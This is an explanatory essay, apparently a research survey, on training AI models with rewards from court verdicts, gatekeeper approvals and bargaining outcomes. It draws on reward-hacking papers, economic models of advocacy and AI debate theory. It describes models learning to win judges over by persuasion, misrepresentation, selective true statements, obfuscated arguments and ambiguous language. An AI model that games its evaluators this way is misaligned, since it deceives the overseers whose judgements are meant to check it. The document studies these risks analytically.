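# Training AI on verdicts, approvals and negotiated deals: does it reward truth or persuasion?

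## What does it mean to train a model on verdicts, approvals or deals?

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model produces an output, a scoring process gives that output a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers apply RL to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, after first training them to predict text. The score can come from a unit test or a proof checker. It can also come from the decision of a court, a journal editor or a customer, in which case the model learns whatever led them to decide in its favour. A model can win such decisions by being right or by being convincing, and the two overlap only in part.

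### How a score becomes behaviour

One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows the mechanics. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer *i* receives a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm works out how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

It then raises the probability of the word choices in answers with a positive "advantage", Aᵢ, and lowers it for those in the other answers. Suppose the answers are eight legal briefs, a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and three briefs win. The mean is 0.375, so before scaling, each winning brief has an advantage of +0.625 and each losing one has −0.375. Every sentence in a winning brief gets the same advantage, including false sentences and ones that made no difference. It takes many cases for training to favor the sentences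 that help to win over the rest.

If all eight briefs win, or all eight lose, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case. This happens often when the reward is pass-or-fail. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that, on a retrieval task requiring expert judgement, rewards varied within only 6.5% of groups when they were binary, compared with 44% when they were graded. A verdict is close to binary, and it comes at the end of a long piece of work.

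Developers get the reward number from three main sources. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check. This method has flourished in mathematics and coding because, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, a program can compare an answer with a known solution. With human feedback, people compare responses. In the usual arrangement, described in *RubricHub* (2026), developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which then guides the training of the first. With AI feedback, another language model judges the responses, often against a written list of criteria. This is cheap, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) points to research in which single AI judges favoured answers because of their position or length, and their judgements varied from run to run.

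Verifiable rewards, which rely on mechanical checks, fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify the answer, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about work whose quality depends on several criteria at once. Experts could score such work, but their time is scarce. Courts, editors and buyers already judge it in large quantities, and someone else pays for the judging. *Reward-on-the-Line* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for using courtroom transcripts, which are public and plentiful and don't require the developer to pay for new annotation.

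### Verdicts, approvals and deals

A *verdict* comes from a neutral judge who hears opposing parties and decides between them. A trial is the standard example, and arbitrations and formal debates judged by a panel work the same way. The judge at least hears from someone with a motive to point out flaws in the winner's argument.

An *approval* comes from a gatekeeper, such as a journal referee, a patent examiner or the maintainer of a software project, who reviews one submission and accepts or rejects it. Usually nobody argues against the submission. The applicant knows more about it than the gatekeeper and chooses much of what the gatekeeper reads.

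In a *deal*, two parties bargain without a judge until both accept the terms or one walks away. A reward for a good price measures how much one party gained. The price is not a claim, so only what the parties tell each other while bargaining can be true or false.

### Predicting an outcome and winning it

Developers can use the same court records for two purposes. They can reward a model for *predicting* what the court decided, so that the reward depends on whether its answer matches an existing decision. Or they can reward it for *winning*, in which case its output goes to the judge and helps cause the decision. A model rewarded for prediction gains nothing by being persuasive, because nobody it could persuade reads its answer.

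In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict the judgments of Chinese criminal courts. The model reads a description of the facts, searches databases of statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines, and then names the applicable law articles, the charge and the prison term. The outcome part of its reward is a weighted sum of scores for how well those three answers match the recorded judgment. Other parts reward valid formatting and well-aimed search queries. On 1,000 single-defendant cases, the finished system matched the court's law articles 82.1% of the time, its charge 79.4% and its prison term 22.1%. The base model, without the training or the search tools, scored 60.9%, 56.9% and 8.7%. Fine-tuning on successful attempts, without reinforcement learning, produced most of that gain, reaching 79.9%, 76.6%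 and 20.0%.

A prediction can match a court's verdict and still be wrong. If the records contain a wrongful conviction, training rewards the model for reproducing it. Yang and colleagues warn that such predictions can inherit errors and social biases from the data.

In its court half, which draws on 1,608 cases from 2010 to 2020, Reward-on-the-Line trains an agent to play a US Supreme Court justice. The agent ranks candidate remarks, and each remark earns a reward with five parts, none of which favors a victory for either side. Three parts measure how close the remark is in meaning to the final decision, to the cited laws and to the object of the case. The fourth measures how emotionally charged the attorney's reply was, on the theory that a clear question draws a definite response. The fifth measures whether the justice's next remark stays on the subject. A later paper by Lin, Deng and colleagues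 (2026) continues in this direction, with agents that question counsel to extract information.

The bargaining half does reward a better result for one party. Here the agent plays the buyer in 5,629 recorded haggles over second-hand goods, and when the parties strike a deal its utility is

U = (seller's target price − agreed price) / (seller's target price − buyer's target price)

If a seller lists a phone at $200, the buyer aims for $140, and it sells for $160, the buyer's utility is 40/60, or about 0.67. Without a sale, it is zero. The reward adds a score for the sentiment of the seller's next message and divides the total by the length of the conversation. It does not depend on whether the buyer's statements were true. It is hard to tell how much this reward changed the agent's bargaining, because Lin and colleagues tested whether the messages it preferred resembled those of successful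 human buyers, but did not measure the prices it could get from a live seller.

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), a simulation of litigation, is a cleaner example of reward for winning. The agent picks from 13 procedural moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle, and a simulated judge rules partly at random. During training, the agent earns reward for each increase in its opponent's burden, receives a much smaller penalty for its own costs and burdens, and gets a bonus or penalty of five points when the case ends. The reward formula has no term for the merits of the case. After 300 practice cases against a simple hand-written opponent, the agent had the highest win rate of the four strategies in the main comparison, 74% with settlements counted as half a win. In a round-robin, it had the advantage only over the opponent it had practised against, so it may have learned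 that opponent's weaknesses more than litigation in general. The agent writes no arguments, so the experiment is relevant to gaming a procedure but provides little evidence about persuasion.

### Who gathers the evidence

In an adversarial procedure, each side investigates the case, finds its own witnesses, chooses its arguments and attacks the other side's. The judge or jury then decides based on what the two sides have presented. Sklansky (2009), in *Anti-Inquisitorialism*, quotes the US Supreme Court's 1991 definition, whose central feature is a judge who does not "conduct the factual and legal investigation himself". Courts in England and the United States broadly follow this model, but lawyers disagree about how passive the judge has to be. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* contrasts a classical version, in which the parties dominate the process, with a later one that would limit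 their control, and notes the concern that a more active judge might weaken the advocates' incentive to fight hard.

In an inquisitorial procedure, an official who belongs to neither side directs the search for evidence, deciding which witnesses to hear and which experts to consult until the file seems complete. The parties' lawyers still argue, but they do not control what evidence the court sees. Criminal courts in France and Germany tend to work this way, as do US federal agencies that regulate technical matters, according to Louisiana State University's law school. Sklansky found no agreement on what makes a system inquisitorial, and actual courts mix inquisitorial and adversarial elements.

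### What a verdict establishes

Under either procedure, a verdict settles whether the evidence met a standard of proof, which is a narrower question than what happened. US criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while most civil suits require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The verdict therefore shows whether the probability of the claim, given the evidence, passed a threshold. In an ordinary civil suit, that threshold is just above 0.5. Criminal courts give no official figure, but commentators often put theirs at 0.9 or higher. A claim that is 80% likely given the evidence should therefore succeed in a civil suit but fail in a criminal trial.

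An acquittal does not prove innocence, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Watts* (1997). Police had found cocaine in Watts's kitchen and two loaded guns in a bedroom closet. A jury convicted him of the drug offence but acquitted him of using a firearm in relation to it. The sentencing judge nevertheless found, by the lower standard of a preponderance of the evidence, that he had possessed the guns in connection with the drugs, and raised his offence level. The Supreme Court allowed this because an acquittal shows only that a reasonable doubt existed. (The US Sentencing Commission restricted this use of acquitted conduct in 2024, but that does not affect the reasoning about standards of proof.) A defence model rewarded for every acquittal would therefore be rewarded in many cases where the client probably committed the offence. The court would have made no mistake in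 those cases, but a developer would be wrong to treat the reward as a label for innocence.

Courts also pursue aims that compete with finding the truth. Thomas (2023), in *Which is better*, quotes the Australian judge Ray Finkelstein's complaint that parties may withhold material facts under privilege and that courts may exclude evidence that would help prove the facts. Privilege lets people speak frankly to their lawyers, and exclusion can discourage unlawful searches. But under these rules, a verdict can be based on less information than the parties or the police have.

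Many disputes are about law, where "correct" means something different. Yang and colleagues give the example of a man who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. Everyone may agree on what he did, but whether it was theft or fraud depends on what the victim intended in handing over the phone and on how the law distinguishes the two crimes. No ruling can change the fact of what the victim intended. How to distinguish the crimes is a question of law, and a high court's answer binds later cases whether or not scholars like the reasoning. Legal philosophers dispute whether the hardest legal questions have a correct answer before a court gives one. A top court's rulings therefore come closer to being an answer key for questions of law than a jury's verdicts do for questions of fact, though a model that argued before that court would help determine which answers count as correct.

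### An early statement of the worry

The concern that training might favour persuasion is older than most of these systems. Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described it in *What failure looks like* and said that none of the essay's concerns were new. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice in an election can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, because the result is quick and easy to measure. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice cannot use trial and error, because what matters is whether her election would help create the kind of society Bob wants. The essay lists pairs of goals, one easy to measure and one hard, and the first is "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true", a contrast Christiano credits to Wei Dai. He argues that machine learning widens the gap between the two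 kinds of goal because it can search through many more strategies than people can.

Verdicts, approvals and deals all belong on the easy side of that list, which makes them convenient rewards. The essay makes a far broader forecast, that humans will slowly lose control as whole institutions come to pursue what they can measure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, doubts that this scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it calls none of its objections decisive. One can share that doubt and still accept the point about Bob, which requires only a judge who is sometimes easier to persuade than to inform.

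An opponent might change this, since they have a strong incentive to expose false arguments. But competition also adds pressure to win. 80,000 Hours, introducing a podcast interview with Christiano, asked whether an expert with the correct view should tell the whole truth, or would have to add persuasive lies to have a chance against a competitor.

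## Why might a reward for winning teach persuasion instead of accuracy?

Suppose a model answers many questions and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. Acceptance earns a reward of 1, rejection earns 0. Let q be the share of the model's answers that are correct, t the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers, and f the rate at which the judge accepts false ones. The average reward is

W = qt + (1 − q)f

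Suppose a fraction q of a model's answers are correct, and that correct answers win at rate t and false ones at rate f. Its overall win rate is then qt + (1 − q)f. Both kinds of win earn the same reward, so the model can earn more by making fewer mistakes or by persuading the judge to accept more of its false answers.

### What each kind of improvement earns

Take a model that is right 60% of the time, and a judge who accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of false ones.

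| Change | Calculation | W |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Ten points more accuracy | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Ten points more acceptance of false answers | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Polish that adds ten points to both t and f | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.78 |

Replacing a false answer with a correct one raises the chance of acceptance from f to t, so the reward gained from accuracy is proportional to t − f, which measures how well the judge tells correct answers from false ones. Skill at passing off errors helps only when the model is wrong, so the gain from it is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the model's chance of being right. Polish, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout, helps every answer, so neither factor reduces the gain from it.

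These payoffs change as the model learns. Once f has risen to 0.6, another ten points of accuracy add only 0.02. If f reaches 0.8, the judge accepts true and false answers equally often, so greater accuracy adds nothing. If the model is already right 90% of the time, raising f by ten points adds just 0.01. The incentive to bluff is therefore strongest on questions the model often gets wrong, which may well be the ones where the judge needs most help.

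In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the table's last row. They showed 14 AI judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only whether an explanation came with the answer. On average, a plain explanation raised acceptance of correct answers from 76.7% to 87.4% and of wrong answers from 57.6% to 70.3%. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 19 points to 17. For a model that is right 60% of the time, those figures imply that explanations would raise W from 0.69 to 0.81 without changing any answers, whereas ten points more accuracy would add about 0.02. Arguments built on 41 deliberate persuasion techniques did no better than plain explanations. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so the strength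 of the incentive to persuade depends a good deal on the judge.

### Random errors and errors the model can cause

A judge who makes mistakes doesn't necessarily teach a model to persuade. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO training with a checker that errs at given rates. If p is the share of wrong answers, they derive

rate of change of p = −η × (t − f)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

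where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except t − f is positive, so discrimination alone decides the direction. Above zero, errors die out. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it unlearns what it knew. A checker with a discrimination of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one but arrives at the same place. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, learning reversed at zero as predicted.

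*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similarly mild damage on programming tasks. One of its checkers failed 15% of good solutions and passed 50% of bad ones, much like the judge in the worked example. With that checker, the model's unit-test score peaked at 0.886, compared with 0.892 for a checker that erred 5% of the time in each direction and 0.781 for one no better than a coin flip. Nearly every setting was run only once, so the small differences mean little, but the overall pattern fits the theory.

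In both experiments the errors were random, so the model could not learn to cause them. Real judges make systematic errors. For example, one may trust long answers, and another may never check citations. False answers that exploit these weaknesses are accepted more often than other false answers, so training makes them more common. This is judge hacking, and it raises f as training goes on. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that drift in this way, but their reassuring result holds only if t stays above f.

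How far f rises depends on what is easier to learn, which the formula for W leaves out. RL strengthens behaviour that already appears in the model's attempts. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a solution with no chance of appearing at the start never appears later, and among several correct solutions, the one that was most likely at the start replaces the others. If the model never gets a question right, reward can't strengthen the correct answer, but it can still strengthen a particular tone, length or level of confidence, because the attempts will differ in those. If the model is right half the time, accuracy may be easier to improve. The same reward could therefore teach mostly accuracy on one set of questions and mostly presentation on another.

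### Advocates with an assigned side

A lawyer usually argues the client's side, whether or not it is right, so q becomes the share of clients whose claims are true. Training can't change that share, so it can only improve t and f.

Raising t makes correct verdicts more likely, as when an advocate finds the alibi witness for an innocent client. But the reward for raising f can be much larger. If a defence model's clients are innocent in 20% of cases, raising its success rate for innocent clients by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to its average reward, while the same increase for guilty clients adds 0.08. Many skills, such as cross-examining well, would raise both t and f.

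Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a nearly pure case. Their model always plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward is the rise in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Logical argument and misrepresentation both went with larger rises, which leaves training free to favour whatever is "easiest to discover and exploit". (What the model learned belongs with the other training results, under "What do models learn when they are rewarded for convincing a judge?")

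A rule against false statements would not remove the problem, because an advocate can mislead with true ones. For example, a prosecutor can dwell on a quarrel the night before the crime and leave out the reconciliation in the morning. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that even when a debate protocol requires accurate reports and reaches the correct verdict, a debater can still choose among acceptable reports to convey something else to the judge. They are concerned with influence beyond the verdict, but an advocate with a weak case can win by using the same freedom to select, frame and order true statements.

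### When only part of the job is measured

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made famous. A court's verdicts may track the truth quite well while nobody trains a model on them, but less well once a model searches for whatever produces them.

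The popular form of Goodhart's law is too sweeping, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a score as the true goal plus an error and study how the goal changes as one selects for higher scores. If the goal and the error are independent, both follow a bell curve, and the goal has twice the variance of the error, about two thirds of each extra point of score is real improvement. But if the error can occasionally be enormous, and tends to be large when the goal is low, selecting hard enough drives the goal to its minimum. This suggests that a judge with a few severe blind spots is a more dangerous source of reward than one with many small ones.

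*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The causal and adversarial ones seem closest to the courtroom. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. Witnesses who know what they saw tend to sound sure, so jurors trust confidence, but training a model to sound sure doesn't give it knowledge. In the adversarial kind, the model manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) does not cover this kind because the models of the time were too weak to do it, and it warns that its results might not carry over to stronger models.

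Economists had worked out a more detailed version of the problem for employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression. The paper also cites a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who cheated in 1989 by giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.

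One of their results concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a job done without any care is worthless. The contractor can shift effort freely between punctuality and care, so any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from care. Under a fixed wage, a contractor who doesn't mind doing some work has no reason to favor either and will divide the effort as the owner asks. The best bonus for punctuality is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

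RL has no close equivalent of a fixed wage, because a model learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward. The nearest option is to leave winning out of the training reward.

The contractor is an extreme case because speed and care compete for the same effort. When one task cannot be measured at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as

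B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The bonus should shrink, perhaps below zero, if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive), and grow if doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). That sign matters a lot for a model rewarded for winning. If finding the right answer makes it easier to convince the judge, a reward for convincing also encourages research.

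Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI and conclude that any optimised model will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. In one of their examples, raters struggle to tell "correct but uncomfortable" answers from "incorrect but pleasing" ones. The reward then overvalues pleasing the user, so the trained model puts too much effort into it. They also note that good formatting takes little effort and factual accuracy takes a lot. But their main proof gives the model a fixed amount of effort and assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it directly. This rules out the favourable case, in which research helps persuasion, so the proof does not support their conclusion for every optimised model.

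### Is the truth cheaper to defend?

In *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a summary of a conversation with John Wentworth, Eli Tyre doubts that the favourable case will hold against skilled debaters, because "any diff between what's true and what's persuasive will be exploited". He compares debate to an efficient market. Suppose people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get. Competition still pushes the price down to the cost of production, but producers make too many lollipops, because demand depends on the pleasure buyers expect rather than the pleasure they get. Competing debaters will likewise supply the most persuasive argument available, which will fit any bias the judge has.

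He adds that truth can be at a disadvantage because it often takes longer to explain. If a false claim fits in a sentence and its refutation needs a textbook, the dishonest side can attack anything in the textbook. One commenter answered that long arguments deserve more suspicion, since each extra step adds a chance of error. That is a fair point about arguments in general, but it doesn't help a judge facing a true claim that needs many steps. Another commenter expected stronger debaters to get better at proving both a claim and its opposite, which here means f catching up with t.

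Tyre's standard is that a judge must *never* find a false argument more appealing than the correct reply to it. That makes sense if the goal is a guarantee of safety. But a training reward can still work despite some such cases, provided they are rare and the model doesn't learn to seek them out.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) take the opposing view in *AI safety via debate*, which proposed the protocol. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they call its truth in any given setting an empirical matter. They illustrate it with a game about a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who has claimed it shows a dog, says the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the patch. Each lie commits Bob to further lies about the surroundings,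 while Alice only has to report what is there. Each debater may reveal one pixel, so Alice can eventually prove a point that Bob disputes. The researchers played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult.

If that holds generally, a high f is hard to sustain and being right becomes the easier way to win. But this requires the model to be free to choose its answer, a point on which Irving and colleagues contrast their design with legal argument. Someone must also have both the motive and the knowledge to expose a lie, which is rarely the case when a gatekeeper reviews a single submission. Finally, the decisive evidence must be available and hard to fake. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden.

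The judge also has to follow the refutation and act on it, even when the lie matches what the judge already believed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that judges can't always settle whether a debater lied, so a rule that liars lose is hard to enforce. Training also has to find the honest strategy with realistic computing power, a requirement set out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The known threat to this is the obfuscated argument, which is so complicated that an honest opponent can't find the flaw. Some formal protocols, including the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), do make honesty the winning strategy under stated assumptions, and the theory of opposed advocates depends on those assumptions.

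Even where the truth is easy to defend, the model has to find it first. Alice could see the photograph, but a model preparing a legal brief or a scientific paper may need hours of research to learn which answer is correct, and it can bluff without doing that research. In the worked example, a point of accuracy earns 0.003 and a point of f (successful bluffing) earns 0.004, so learning to be right is the better use of effort only if a point of accuracy, research included, takes less than three quarters as much effort as a point of f.

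## In theory, when does competition between two advocates bring out the truth?

Economists have modelled contests between opposed parties since the 1980s, mostly to find out whether the judge will decide correctly. In 2018, computer scientists began looking for rules of debate under which an AI model does best by answering honestly.

### Opponents who can prove what they know

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered a decision-maker who must learn the facts from people who have a stake in the outcome and can hide evidence but can't forge it. Suppose a fire ruined $100,000 of a plaintiff's goods, but she sold the salvage for $40,000, so the correct award is $60,000. She shows the judge her invoices and leaves out the sale. A naive judge, who takes evidence at face value, would award $100,000. The defendant would then overpay by $40,000,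 so he shows the judge proof of the sale. Any wrong award hurts one of the two parties, and that party has the evidence to correct it.

Without the defendant, the judge would have to know which documents the plaintiff could produce and assume the worst about any she withheld. She would then disclose almost everything, because withholding a document would usually hurt her case more than disclosing it. Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, point out that this reasoning fails if a party may have no evidence at all, since it may be silent only because it has nothing to disclose.

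The result with a naive judge depends on the strong assumptions that both sides know all the facts, can prove them at no cost and have exactly opposed interests. Even then, only the decision is sure to be right. The plaintiff did no better by hiding the sale than she would have by mentioning it, so training an AI model in her role would not reward candor.

### Paying people to look for evidence

In most disputes, someone has to find the evidence first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask why an organisation would pay two partisans to search when it could pay one neutral investigator. In their model, the organisation can't see how hard anyone searched and can base pay only on the final decision.

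Suppose, for example, that a city must decide whether to expand a bus service, cut it or leave it alone. Each search for evidence, whether for expanding or for cutting, costs the searcher 1 and succeeds 30% of the time. If evidence turns up on only one side, the city acts on it. Otherwise, it leaves the service alone. A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the city acts has a 30% chance of the bonus after searching one side. Searching the other side too raises that only to 42%, because the city doesn't act if both searches succeed. The bonus must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, to make the second search worthwhile, so the city pays at least 3.5 on average for two searches that cost 2.

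An advocate who is paid a bonus only when their own side wins has a 21% chance of earning it if they search for evidence and no chance if they don't. A bonus of about 4.8 is enough to make them search, and the two advocates together cost the city 2 on average. A neutral investigator who found evidence on both sides would also be tempted to hide the evidence for one side.

If the city could pay for each piece of evidence, one investigator would cost no more than two advocates. The case for advocates is therefore strongest when only the outcome can be rewarded, as with a model trained on verdicts.

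Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who relies on the parties (the adversarial procedure). He found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. His explanation is that making a party better informed brings increasing returns, while making the arbitrator better informed does not. A well-informed party can prove more, and the arbitrator can also infer more from its failure to prove something.

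Here is a simplified case. The facts are equally likely to favour either side. A plaintiff who is in the right can prove it 80% of the time, and a defendant who is in the right can prove it 40% of the time. An arbitrator working alone discovers the truth 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, which makes 80% of decisions correct. An arbitrator who hears the parties, and rules against the plaintiff when neither has proof, is right 90% of the time. (If both parties could prove a good case 60% of the time, the two procedures would tie, so the example captures only part of Shin's result.)

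Unequal access to the facts helps here because the arbitrator knows which side has better access. An arbitrator who mistook one side for the other, and ruled against the defendant when neither side had proof, would be right only 70% of the time, which is worse than investigating alone.

### Evidence that parties can fake

All these results assume genuine evidence. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, let the parties distort it at a price, for example because expert witnesses charge more the further they stretch the truth. If the true damages are x and the plaintiff claims x_A, her testimony costs

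c + ½(x_A − x)²

where c is the fixed cost of testifying. She inflates the claim until a little more exaggeration would cost as much as it adds to the award, which happens at x_A = x + 1. The arbiter expects this, subtracts 1 and awards the right amount. The plaintiff gains nothing by exaggerating, but she can't afford to stop, because the arbiter would subtract 1 from an honest claim too.

If the arbiter also hears the defendant, it averages the two claims, so each party has half as much influence and shifts its claim by half as much, or 0.5. The total cost of falsification falls from 0.5 to 0.25, though the parties now pay the fixed cost twice. If they testify in turn, they can both tell the truth in equilibrium (a set of strategies where no party gains by changing only its own), because the second party would answer an exaggeration with one of its own. But the equilibrium in which both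 exaggerate still exists, so taking turns doesn't guarantee honesty.

In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2011) let the parties choose whether to testify. At most one does. The plaintiff testifies if damages are well above what the court would award without testimony, and the defendant testifies if they are well below it. When the parties spend heavily on falsification and testifying otherwise costs little, an arbiter does better by ordering both to testify than by leaving the choice to them.

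In the 2009 model, false testimony wastes money but never misleads the arbiter, who knows exactly how much lying costs. If distortion cost half as much, the plaintiff would exaggerate by 2, and the arbiter would have to know to subtract 2. A language model, by contrast, can write a false citation about as easily as a true one. Its skill at lying may also change during training, so a judge's correction may stop being accurate.

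### Questioning that makes the truth look false

In common-law trials, lawyers try to expose concealment through cross-examination. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but also warned that a lawyer could use it to "make the truth appear like falsehood".

Fluet and Lanzi's 2021 paper shows how the warning can come true even with a perfectly rational court. In their example, a patient sues over a treatment that caused harm. Careless treatment always causes harm, while careful treatment harms only the few patients with a particular pre-existing condition. Half of all patients have an old medical record that shows whether they had the condition. Plaintiffs hide records that show it, and the defendant finds these 70% of the time. The court rules for the plaintiff unless the defendant produces such a record,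 and it gets 20.9% of cases wrong.

Now the defendant's lawyer may question the plaintiff. The questions always expose a plaintiff who is hiding a record, but they also make 25.7% of plaintiffs with no record look as if they are hiding one. When the questioning goes badly for the plaintiff, the court puts the probability of careless treatment at exactly 50%, just low enough for the defendant to win. The court would be wrong in half of those cases whichever way it ruled, so the error rate stays at 20.9%, but some errors that used to hurt defendants now hurt plaintiffs.

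However, the defendant no longer needs to look for records. Once he stops, the court has more reason to suspect any plaintiff who doesn't produce one. The defendant's lawyer can then succeed with cruder questions, which make 92.3% of the plaintiffs without a record look deceptive. The error rate rises to 33.4%.

Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, add re-examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions. They give numbers for a dispute in which a court that saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time:

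| Procedure | Honest parties who appear to conceal | Concealing parties caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

Re-examination helps because the party's own lawyer can ask the follow-up questions that the cross-examiner avoided. Questions that work mainly by confusing honest people then no longer help the cross-examiner. The outcome is the same as if a neutral judge had done the questioning. Even so, the party with the burden of proof searches less than it would without any questioning, because it wins less often. With a different kind of test, which more readily suggests concealment than rules it out, accuracy was 71.7% with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with re-examination, both lower than with no questioning.

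An AI critic rewarded for making a judge doubt an answer has the same incentive as a cross-examiner, which is a reason to let the answer's author reply. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that removing the replies barely changed judging accuracy on some code and logic tasks. But it measured this when the models were used, not during training, and the problem Fluet and Lanzi describe arises only after the critic has adapted to what wins.

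### Debate about problems too hard for the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie has a mathematical counterpart. Some claims have a proof that a judge can check quickly. For example, a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution. The claim that White can force a win from some chess position usually has no such proof, because it would have to cover every possible reply by Black. Two perfect players can still settle the claim with a single game. If it is true, White wins whatever Black does, and the judge only needs to know the rules.

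Irving and colleagues generalised this idea by proving that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fast computations can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without the debaters, the judge could decide only questions that are quick to solve directly, which most computer scientists believe is a far smaller class. Debate helps because a false answer to a big question must rest on at least one false answer to a smaller one. The honest debater points to that smaller answer, the liar has to defend it with further claims, and this continues until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

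In an early test, Irving and colleagues used a program that judged handwritten digits from a few pixels. It recognised 59.4% of digits from six pixels. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the outset, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Liars did much better when they could change their answer during the game.

### Flaws that nobody can find

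The PSPACE proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, but a real debater may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem of obfuscated arguments with a number N that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, but finding its factors is impractical. A dishonest debater says that N is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and N into, say, ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least eight of these ten claims are true. The honest debater has to challenge a false one but can only guess which. If the guess is right, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten more. The debate almost certainly ends on a true claim, so the dishonest debater wins.

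Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this tactic emerged naturally in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020. A losing debater doesn't need a well-designed trick, though. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a losing debater might complicate the debate just to make the outcome more random, as players sometimes do in the board game Go.

According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the experiments with human debaters also showed that debaters could win by a simpler trick, using ambiguous language. Barnes and Christiano responded with a form of cross-examination in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which a court can't do with a human witness. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since then, so it can't adjust its account of what it meant to fit.

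One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would make debate much less efficient.

### The prover-estimator protocol

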